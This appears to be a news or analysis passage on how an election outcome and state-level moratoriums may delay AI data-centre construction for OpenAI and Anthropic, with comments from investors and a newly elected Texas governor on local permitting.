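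By the morning after the election, senior leaders at OpenAI were discussing whether they would have to lower expectations for the company's data-centre capacity in 2027. Anthropic had already warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent facilities it needs. Pat Grady, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, expected data centres to take longer to build because of the results. Other analysts thought that states would regulate data centres more tightly rather than ban them, and that projects would move.

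If the delays are large, the public will have slowed America down in the race with China without voting on it. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, has said she would block a data centre's permit if residents hadn't had a say. Those residents may well agree that America should stay ahead of China, but a developer will still have to persuade them that the data centre's water use is acceptable.
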